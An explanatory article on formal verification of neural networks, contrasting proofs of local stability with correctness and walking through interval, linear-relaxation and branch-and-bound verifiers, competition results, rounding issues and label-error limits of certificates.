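# Proving that a neural network is stable and proving that it is correct

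## What is a neural network verified against?

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. A proof covers every input in the set, including those that nobody thought to test. The subject grew out of formal methods, an older discipline in which engineers prove properties of ordinary software, such as the programs that help control aircraft. They have always had to write down what a program should do before they could prove that it does so.

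For many programs this is easy. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1949 that a short program for factorials always stops and always returns the factorial of its input. The factorial already had a mathematical definition, so Turing had something to hold the program against. Sorting works the same way. A sorting program is correct if

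- its output is in order, and
- its output contains the same items as its input.

Both lines are needed, because a program that returned only zeros would always satisfy the requirement of order. Neither line specifies how the program sorts. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes the two lines as one logical formula, which a computer can in principle check for a given network.

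Nobody has two such lines for "this picture shows a cat". Bollig remarks that anyone who could write them would probably not need a neural network.

### A function made of numbers

A trained network is as definite a mathematical object as a sorting program. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. The network computes its output in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds numbers called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The most common choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

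During training, a computer adjusts the network's weights and biases until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples are close to the answers people have attached to those examples. The weights and biases are then fixed, so the same input always produces the same output.

Training a neural network does not produce a description of the function it computes. Bollig illustrates this with two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. In the first, all the weights are 1, −1 or 0, and algebra shows that it computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The second has weights like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. A reader may guess that it is supposed to return the maximum and misses slightly. That guess comes from outside the network, and without it there is no reason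 to call 92.79 an error.

### Specifications and verifiers

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It usually consists of a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). A network N meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. If the network does not, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ. Albarghouthi gives a toy example in which the function adds 1 to its input, Φ is "x is at most 0.1" and Ψ is "the output is at most 1". The input 0.1 gives 1.1, which is enough to refute the specification. Testing inputs one by one could never prove a specification like this, because infinitely many inputs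 satisfy Φ.

Two words describe how far to trust a verifier. It is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. An incomplete verifier can raise false alarms, failing to prove something that is in fact true. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement of every formal method and completeness as something that tools often have to give up. They also point to some fine print: the soundness of network verifiers typically holds for exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds its results. (How verifiers arrive at their proofs is the subject of the next section.)

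Soundness and completeness describe how well a verifier's report fits the specification it received, not whether that specification was the right one. Most verifiers accept specifications in a shared language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extends the language so that a specification can involve several networks, or a network's hidden layers. Somebody still has to decide what to specify, and some researchers, including Albarghouthi, think this is harder than proving that a network meets the specification.

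### Stability and correctness

The property that researchers most often give to verifiers is stability, which most papers call local robustness. It starts from a reference input x, say one particular photograph, and a chosen distance ε. All the inputs within ε of x make up the perturbation ball. A network f is stable at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the label that the network gives to x and the double bars stand for some measure of distance. For a network that outputs a quantity instead of a label, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use a looser version in which the output may move by at most a small set amount.

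Albarghouthi uses the example of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The input condition is that every pixel of x′ lies within 0.1 of the same pixel in the reference image, and the output condition is that x′ gets the same label as the reference image. A proof that the first condition implies the second covers infinitely many images, including slightly brighter or darker copies of the 7 and copies in which some pixels are slightly brighter and others slightly darker.

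Stability came to dominate the field partly because researchers had found a real defect to guard against. Changes too small for a person to notice could flip the answers of even very accurate networks. The specification also takes almost no effort to write, because it uses the network's own output, f(x), in place of the right answer. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) give much the same explanation in *The CAISAR Platform*. They write that for images and text, a specification of the full task is often impractical if not impossible, whereas stability remains well defined.

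Correctness needs an ingredient from outside the network. Call it the oracle, O: whatever fixes the true answer for an input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it as a function that gives every possible input its true label, or a "garbage" label if the input does not show anything that belongs to the task. For handwritten digits the oracle is the judgement of people looking at the image. A network is correct if

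f(x′) = O(x′) for every input x′ of interest.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines an error as a legitimate input on which the network and a human "decision oracle" disagree.

The stability formula covers one ball and the correctness formula covers all inputs of interest, but the more important difference is that stability compares the network with itself, while correctness compares it with the truth. Extending the range of the stability formula does not change this. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in a large region, lead to nearby outputs. That is a much more demanding property, but it still compares the network with itself. Nobody can simply give the correctness formula to a verifier, either. The verifier can calculate f(x) because it has the weights, but for photographs, O depends on what people would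 say, and nobody has a formula for that.

Even specialists easily lose the distinction between stability and correctness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes local robustness in its introduction as a requirement that the network label every perturbed input "correctly", but its formal definition requires only the same label as the reference input. A network that labels a handwritten 7 as a 1, and every image in the surrounding ball as a 1 too, meets the formal definition but not the introduction's description.

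### The claim of 2019

*Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (deep learning), a survey published in January 2019 by Gaétan Hains, Arvid Jakobsson and Youry Khmelevsky, stated the problem outright. Hains and Jakobsson worked at Huawei, which was building image-recognition systems, and the survey concerns what it would take to trust such systems in, for example, a self-driving car. It counted about two papers a year on the safety of these systems between 2003 and 2014, then three in 2015, seven in 2016, sixteen in 2017 and nine in 2018. It connected the 2017 peak with the first demonstrations that a computer could feasibly prove stability.

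They welcomed those demonstrations, calling stability analysis a "ray of hope" and a "partial substitute" for fully specifying and verifying a network. The usual methods follow the branches of a program, so they have little to analyse in a network, whose behaviour depends mostly on its numerical values. But even a successful stability proof, they wrote, guarantees only that the network's behaviour is "unchanged from its training". They added that nobody can verify whether the trained behaviour was correct and complete, "for lack of a specification".

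The wording about training is a little loose. A verifier compares the finished network's outputs with one another and does not examine its training. If the reference input is a training example that the network learned correctly, then the answer from training does apply to the whole ball. But networks get some of their training examples wrong, and the reference input may not be a training example. In those cases, the network's output at x applies to the whole ball, whether or not it is correct. The guarantee is therefore somewhat weaker than Hains and colleagues put it, which helps their argument. They also make the same mistake as Fukuda and colleagues when they define an adversarial example, the kind of input that stability proofs are meant to exclude, as a slightly altered input whose classification is "different, hence wrong". The "hence" holds only if the original answer was right and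 the alteration has not changed the true answer.

In their survey, Hains and colleagues note that aircraft collision avoidance, the subject of a well-known verification of networks by Guy Katz and colleagues, had a well-defined safety specification, unlike image recognition. Their claim is therefore about tasks for which nobody has written down the right answers, and it does not prove that networks in general cannot be verified.

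Earlier in the survey, Hains and colleagues raise two questions about any attempt to build correctness out of stability. One is how designers can be certain that their reference data are "in some sense correct and complete". The data need to be correct because a wrong label on a reference input is also wrong for the ball around it, or at least the proof would not reveal the error. They also need to be complete, because a kind of input that is missing from the data gets no ball. Six years later, Cordeiro and colleagues described the same difficulty from the verifier's side. A specification should cover the inputs that a network will receive in use, but in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of those inputs, so people use small regions around each training example instead. Hains and colleagues thought active learning, in which a system requests more data from people where its classifications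 are ambiguous, might offer a practical way forward.

The other question is how to choose the distance. Shifting the value of every pixel in the handwritten 7 by 0.1 is harmless, and so is adding a speck that turns a single black pixel white. One common measure of distance is the largest change in any pixel, which puts the shifted image 0.1 away from the original and the speckled image 1 away. Another is the sum of all the changes, which puts the shifted image 78.4 away and the speckled image 1 away. A ball of radius 0.1 on the largest-change measure therefore contains only the shifted image of the two, while a ball of radius 1 on the sum measure contains only the speckled one. Widening the largest-change ball to radius 1 would bring in the speckled image, but since pixels run from 0 to 1, that ball would contain every possible image, including all the 3s and 8s. Choosing a distance means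 judging which images ought to count as the same, and that judgement is part of the missing specification.

Yichen Yang and Martin Rinard of MIT independently made the same distinction in the same year. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), they observe that a stable output need not be correct, because only the hand-labelled point at the centre of each region a verifier examines has a defined right answer. They thought the missing answers could be supplied, and did so for one small task, working out a camera's position from a picture of a road, by using a model of the scene.

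## How does a verifier prove that a network's answer does not change?

A verifier cannot run the network on every input in a perturbation ball, so it computes a range that must contain every output the network can produce from those inputs. It then checks whether that range includes a different answer. When there are many possible labels, the verifier computes a range for each margin, which is the score of the label at the reference input minus the score of another label. If the range for every margin lies above zero, no input in the ball gets a different label.

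Verification methods differ in how closely the calculated range fits the true one, and in how much computing they need. A network small enough to work out by hand shows the differences. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The network's answer is "positive" if y is above 0 and "not positive" otherwise. At the reference input (1, 0) both units output 1, so y is 1 and the answer is "positive". Let ε be 0.2 for each input separately, so x₁ can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2. The verifier has to prove that y stays above 0 for every input in these ranges.

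### Intervals and other shapes

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Its highest value is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. The sum x₁ + x₂ also lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Adding the two lower bounds and subtracting 1 gives 0.2, and doing the same with the upper bounds gives 1.8. Therefore y lies between 0.2 and 1.8, which proves that the answer is "positive" everywhere in the ball.

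For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the rule as

lowest = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, highest = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where l and u list the lowest and highest inputs to the layer, W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. This costs only a few times as much as running the network once.

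The true range of y is narrower, from 0.6 to 1.4. Inside this ball both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, and x₂ cancels out. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it computes the lower bound of h₁ with x₂ = 0.2 and the lower bound of h₂ with x₂ = −0.2, although x₂ cannot have both values at once.

At ε = 0.2, the interval bounds are loose but still prove that the network is stable. At ε = 0.3, they give a range from −0.2 to 2.2, while the true range is 0.4 to 1.6. The network is still stable, but the interval method can no longer prove it, which is the kind of false alarm an incomplete verifier can produce.

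In deep networks, looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect by replacing a tighter method with intervals in some of the middle layers of handwritten-digit networks with 256 units per layer. The final bounds did not change for a two-layer network. They changed by about 4 to 6 for a four-layer network and by 750 or more for a six-layer network, which makes the six-layer bounds useless for a proof.

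Intervals are the simplest case of abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of ordinary software. The analyst encloses all possible values in a shape that is easy to calculate with, then calculates how each step of the program changes the shape. With intervals, the shape is a box. A zonotope is a more flexible shape that keeps track of where the uncertainty comes from. In the example, x₁ would be written as 1 + 0.2a and x₂ as 0.2b, where a and b can be anything from −1 to 1. Then h₁ is 1 + 0.2a − 0.2b and h₂ is 1 + 0.2a + 0.2b. The b terms cancel, so y is 1 + 0.4a, which gives the exact range. However, the verifier has to carry a longer formula for every unit in the network.

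### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation also delays calculating y's range. The verifier first works backwards from the output to express y as a formula in the inputs, then finds the formula's lowest and highest possible values. Here both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so the formula is 2x₁ − 1, which gives the exact range.

The difficulty lies in undecided ReLUs, those whose input can be negative for some points in the ball and positive for others. Such a unit has a bend, and no single straight line describes it. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, encloses the bend between two lines. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

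λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

To see what this loses, move the reference input to (0, 0) and set ε to 0.4. At the centre y is −1, so the answer is "not positive", and the verifier must now prove that y never rises above 0. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ range from −0.8 to 0.8, so both ReLUs are undecided. The upper lines are

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 0.8)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 0.8)/2.

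Adding them gives y ≤ x₁ − 0.2, which is at most 0.2. This is tighter than the interval bound of 0.6, but it is still above zero, so it does not prove that the network is stable. The true maximum of y is −0.2, so the network is stable here even though this bound cannot show it.

| Ball | Intervals | Linear relaxation | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| around (1, 0), ε = 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
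| around (1, 0), ε = 0.3 | −0.2 to 2.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| around (0, 0), ε = 0.4 | −1 to 0.6 | −1 to 0.2 | −1 to −0.2 |

The lower bound depends on the slope λ chosen for the lower line. In the ball around (0, 0), setting λ to 1 for both units gives a lower bound of −1.8, while setting it to 0 gives −1, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN gives every undecided unit one or more adjustable slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result still holds if the ascent stops early, though the bound may be looser.

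CROWN takes more computation than using intervals. It needs l and u for a unit before it can draw the lines, so it makes a separate backward pass for each layer.

### Exact solving

A ReLU with input z and output h has two cases. Either z is at least 0 and h equals z, or z is at most 0 and h equals 0. Within one combination of cases the network is linear, and linear problems are easy to solve. An exact method covers all the combinations, but 50 undecided units already have about 10¹⁵ of them.

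Satisfiability solvers search for a counterexample. A solver assumes that some input in the ball gives the wrong answer, picks a case for one unit, works out what follows and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. If every path ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample, so the property is proved. Around (0, 0), if the first unit is off, h₁ is 0 and y is h₂ − 1, which is at most −0.2 whether the second unit is on or off. That is too low for a wrong answer, so the solver can record "first unit off" as impossible and skip both combinations that include it. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, records contradictions in this way.

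A mixed-integer program gives each undecided unit a switch d that must be 0 or 1, and adds four linear conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

The conditions force h to equal z when d = 1 and to equal 0 when d = 0. General-purpose optimisation software can then look for the largest or smallest y. If the switch d may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions combine into h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. So the linear method solves an easier version of the exact problem, in which units can be partly on.

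Exact methods raise no false alarms, but they can be slow. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks. One set of test problems in the field's annual competition does the same with random formulas, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

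### Branch and bound

The most successful verifiers combine bounds that are fast to compute with exact case-splitting. They usually begin with a quick search for a counterexample, since finding one proves that the answer can change. If the search fails, they calculate bounds for the whole ball. If the bounds are too loose, they split the problem in two, calculate tighter bounds for each part, and keep splitting the parts not yet proven.

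Around (0, 0) with ε = 0.4, linear relaxation got stuck at y ≤ 0.2. Branch and bound finishes the proof with two splits:

- Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the first unit is off. With h₁ = 0 and the upper line for h₂, y is at most 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. This part is proved.
- Where x₁ ≥ x₂, h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂, but the line for h₂ still allows y to reach 0.2. The verifier splits this part again, on the sign of x₁ + x₂.
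  - Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, y is 2x₁ − 1, at most −0.2.
  - Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, y is x₁ − x₂ − 1, also at most −0.2.

The three finished parts cover the whole ball, so y never rises above 0. There were four combinations, but the verifier needed only three parts because one bound was enough for two of them. On a large network, almost all the gain comes from covering combinations together in this way. In the worst case, none can be covered together, and the number of parts doubles with every undecided unit.

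A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs instead of the cases of the units. This suits networks with few inputs, such as aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. An image has thousands of inputs, so halving every range just once would produce far too many pieces to check.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, comes from a group centred on the University of Illinois. It adds a set of adjustable numbers, β, which bring the conditions of each split into the bound calculation. The tool therefore does not have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each part. It can process thousands of parts together as large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well.

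### How far the tools reach

VNN-COMP, an annual contest held since 2020, runs verification tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, or sets of test problems, and the extended track had 9.

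The next edition, in July 2026, had eleven teams, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck, a new tool that two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, was close behind with 3,108.

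A verifier can settle a problem by proving the network stable or by finding a counterexample. Of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 results, 1,182 were counterexamples. For a set of networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved stability in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. The success rate is also weak evidence about networks in general, because the proposers choose the problems and the time limits, and for several benchmarks they removed the images that simple methods could already handle.

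SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry, gives a rough idea of how much more elaborate methods add. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On a malware-detection benchmark it proved 120 properties to the winner's 121, but it proved none on the harder image benchmarks. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branch and bound, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

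The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases) and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but in some of them only one pixel can vary, which makes the problem much easier than the network's size suggests. Networks with a more complicated structure are hard to verify even when they are far smaller. The contest's vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, scored 200 out of 200. But the proposers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, and no tool found any, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored the same.

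Memory is another limit. A single layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs has about 4 gigabytes of weights, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed almost 27 gigabytes to run CROWN on a network built around it. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed, but for deeper networks their way of splitting it loosened the bounds because it relied on intervals in the middle layers. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39%. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, and this second method does not split them.

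### What the benchmarks test

The proposers' descriptions show what kind of property each regular benchmark of 2026 contains:

| Property | Benchmarks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 11 | 2,227 |
| Some other property | 9 | 754 |
| Both kinds | 2 | 182 |
| Unclear from the descriptions | 2 | 210 |

Stability accounts for just under half of the benchmarks and about two thirds of the problems. Almost half of the stability problems come from one benchmark on sentences. Its networks label sentences that another program has turned into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. A benchmark for indoor robots uses small camera movements instead of changes to separate pixels. It covers the images from a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree.

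None of the nine benchmarks in the second row specifies what an ordinary photograph shows. Two are artificial, with randomly generated formulas or networks. One tests whether a network stays close to a linear approximation of itself, and another uses a second network to evaluate the pictures that the first generates. The other five come from aircraft collision avoidance, control systems, power grids and computer systems, where people can base a precise specification on physics, engineering rules or stored data. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers a separate contest for networks in control loops.

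### Certified accuracy

A proof for one ball is a certificate. To summarise a whole network, researchers take a set of labelled test images and count those that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves stability. The resulting share is the certified accuracy. It depends on ε as well as on the network. (What it says about correctness is a matter for the next section.)

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and ε = 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for recent networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

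| ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At the smaller distance, the verifier certifies a correct label for about two thirds of the test images. At the larger distance, it does so for roughly a third, and the network mislabels more than four in ten of the unperturbed images. Of the two networks at 2/255, the wider one is more accurate but has lower certified accuracy. The verifier's timeouts could account for this difference.

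These networks owe their certificates to special training. Instead of reducing only the error on each training example, certified training reduces an upper limit on the error anywhere in the ball around it, so that the finished network is easier to verify. The most successful methods calculate that limit with plain intervals, loose as they are. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α × (upper limit on the error) + (1 − α) × (error at the worst point that an attack finds),

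where α sets how much weight the provable limit gets. More weight tends to bring more certificates and lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

Progress has been uneven. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods equally carefully and compared the best compromises each could reach. At 2/255, the newer methods did better. At 8/255, all four performed about equally well, including the original interval method from the late 2010s, and they conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled. They also found that researchers commonly tune methods on the same test images they use to report results. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

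The proofs take a lot of computation. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with the 1,000-second limit and 208 hours with a 100-second limit. The shorter limit did not change which networks offered the best compromises.

### Real numbers and the program that runs

The calculations above are exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds after every operation, usually to 32 bits or fewer, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. The proof may therefore apply to a slightly different function from the one the computer runs.

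A property proved in exact arithmetic can fail in the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

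An error in the seventh decimal place cannot invalidate the proof for the ball around (1, 0), where y is at least 0.6. But a branch-and-bound verifier stops as soon as its bound exceeds zero, and the margin may be very small. Rounding errors can also build up over many layers. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which the discrepancies were large enough to invalidate many proofs. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, unless its developers take special care.

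One remedy is to widen the bounds at each step by enough to cover the rounding. PyRAT, a French verifier that came third in 2026, does this soundly on ordinary processors, according to its developers. They do not make the same claim for graphics processors, where it runs faster.

A more thorough remedy is to verify the code that runs. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test problems as C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight leading software verification tools on them. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code for standard mathematical functions, which the tools often lacked, hardly helped. Most of the tools improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the test problems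 came out, but methods that account for the actual arithmetic still cannot handle networks anywhere near the size of those in VNN-COMP.

Rounding has also caused trouble for the competition. Its judges used to accept counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input condition exactly, and the judges run it on one fixed version of the software. If the resulting output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the judges' software also rounds.

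A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" depends on the verifier's own code. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong verdict in 2026 on a benchmark that its own team had designed to expose unsound verifiers, and NeuralSAT gave 94. The judges catch a false "proved" only if some tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and optimisation. Its maker describes its "proved" verdicts as unsound, but it still received full marks on two benchmarks. The organisers eventually aim to require every tool to supply its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

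## Why does a proof of stability not show that the answer is right?

Suppose that the verifier has no bugs and that rounding does no harm. The certificate is then simply true: f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ in the ball. Correctness on the same ball means that f(x′) = O(x′), where O is the oracle, which gives the true answer. To get from the certificate to correctness, somebody has to add two premises:

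- The network is right at the reference input, so f(x) = O(x).
- The true answer stays the same throughout the ball, so O(x) = O(x′).

Together, these equations give f(x′) = f(x) = O(x) = O(x′). In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call the premise f(x) = O(x) "initial correctness" and the premise O(x) = O(x′) "truth proximity". They note that both hold in some natural situations but not in general.

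Both premises are necessary. If a stable network is right on the whole ball, it is right at the centre. The true answer must also be constant on the ball, because it matches the network's answer, which is constant there. So a network certified as stable is right on the whole ball exactly when both premises hold.

That argument shows only that the network is right within one ball. To conclude that it will be right in use, one must also know that every input it will receive lies in a ball where the certificate and both premises hold. The verifier does not prove this third premise or the other two.

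### One certificate, three true rules

The stability proof for the small network in the previous section doesn't use the meaning of "positive". It shows that in the ball of radius ε = 0.2 around (1, 0), the output y lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the network answers "positive" throughout. Suppose "positive" really means that x₁ is above some threshold. In this ball x₁ runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so if the threshold is 1.2 or higher, the answer is wrong at every point even though the proof still holds.

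| "Positive" really means | At the centre | On the ball |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ above 0.5 | right | right everywhere |
| x₁ above 0.9 | right | wrong on a quarter (x₁ from 0.8 to 0.9) |
| x₁ above 1.1 | wrong | wrong on three quarters (x₁ from 0.8 to 1.1) |

The network, the bounds and the certificate are the same in all three cases. When the threshold is 0.9, the certificate even guarantees a mistake somewhere in the ball, because it proves that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, and the correct answer changes at 0.9.

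Even with the favourable threshold of 0.5, the network can be wrong elsewhere. At the reference input (0, 2), h₁ is 0, h₂ is 2 and y is 1. With ε = 0.2, the output again lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the verifier certifies "positive" with the same margin as before. But x₁ is at most 0.2 in this ball, so "positive" is the wrong answer for every input in it.

A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable, since, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes, no perturbation can change its output. Every input therefore has a certificate of any size, even if the network labels it wrongly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Position*, a paper on computer security. They stress that a certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current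 label is right. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, and the certified distance may then be the distance back to the right answer. Altered inputs may tend to have smaller certificates, since they often lie near a boundary between labels, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

A larger ball is not necessarily better evidence either. Diochnos and colleagues studied simple rules that answer "yes" when certain switches are all on. Suppose the true rule requires two switches, and a learned rule requires those two and 18 others. In a random setting about ten of the 20 switches are off, so an attacker has to flip about ten to change the learned rule's answer. But it takes only one flip on average to turn on both switches in the true rule, and the learned rule almost always still answers "no" when the correct answer is now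 "yes". Diochnos and colleagues proved that the distance to a real error depends on the size of the smaller rule, whereas the distance to a changed answer grows with the size of the learned rule. This means a learned rule can look more robust because it is too strict.

### Errors learned in training

A certificate proves that the network's own output is stable, not that it matches the training labels, although Hains and colleagues used the phrase "unchanged from its training". Suppose a photograph of a cat was labelled "dog" in the training data. If the network answers "cat" despite that label, the certificate is for "cat", and the network is right where its training data is wrong. If the network learned the label and answers "dog", any certificate is for "dog".

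The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they form a pattern. A network that memorises one isolated mistake, such as a cat labelled "dog", has a small region of "dog" surrounded by "cat", and a small perturbation can cross the boundary. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that adding random wrong labels to training data sharply raised the error rate under attack, while the ordinary test error grew much more slowly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that networks which fit such noisy data perfectly must be vulnerable to attack. It also cites earlier work in which networks trained to resist attacks did not memorise the noise at all. Demanding stability therefore gives some protection against scattered mistakes.

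A proof of stability offers much less protection against consistent labeling errors than against isolated ones. If people label every white van "ambulance", the wrong answers are not surrounded by right ones that would make the network unstable. The network can learn a broad region of "ambulance" and be stable over most of it.

Experiments show that systematic errors in labels can escape notice. For *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), researchers put such errors into the training labels and tracked accuracy on validation data, the examples held back to check a network. When the validation labels contained the same errors, the models appeared to perform well even with up to 25% of the labels wrong. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) compares random and systematic label errors in networks that outline structures in heart ultrasound images. A standard network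 trained on labels with random errors still did fairly well on the test set, but systematic errors hurt its performance more.

Neither experiment used a verifier, so they do not show how many of the learned errors a verifier would have certified. But consistent errors are the ones a network can learn as a general rule, and a general rule can be stable. The 2022 work on label noise also found that human labellers' natural mistakes harm robustness less than uniformly random ones, so real labelling mistakes are harder to detect by looking for instability.

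A network can also learn the wrong thing from labels that are all correct, by relying on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Researchers call this a shortcut. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, a review from 2026, describes studies at several institutions of networks meant to find lung disease in chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of the networks relied on the font of a hospital's text annotations, on chest drains, or on whether the patient was lying down for a portable scanner, as very ill patients often are.

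A perturbation ball is a poor test of whether a network relies on the wrong feature. At ε = 8/255, each pixel can change only slightly, but removing a chest drain from an X-ray takes large changes to many pixels, so every image in the ball shows the same drain. A network that relies only on the drain can therefore be stable throughout the ball, and a certificate of its stability would be valid.

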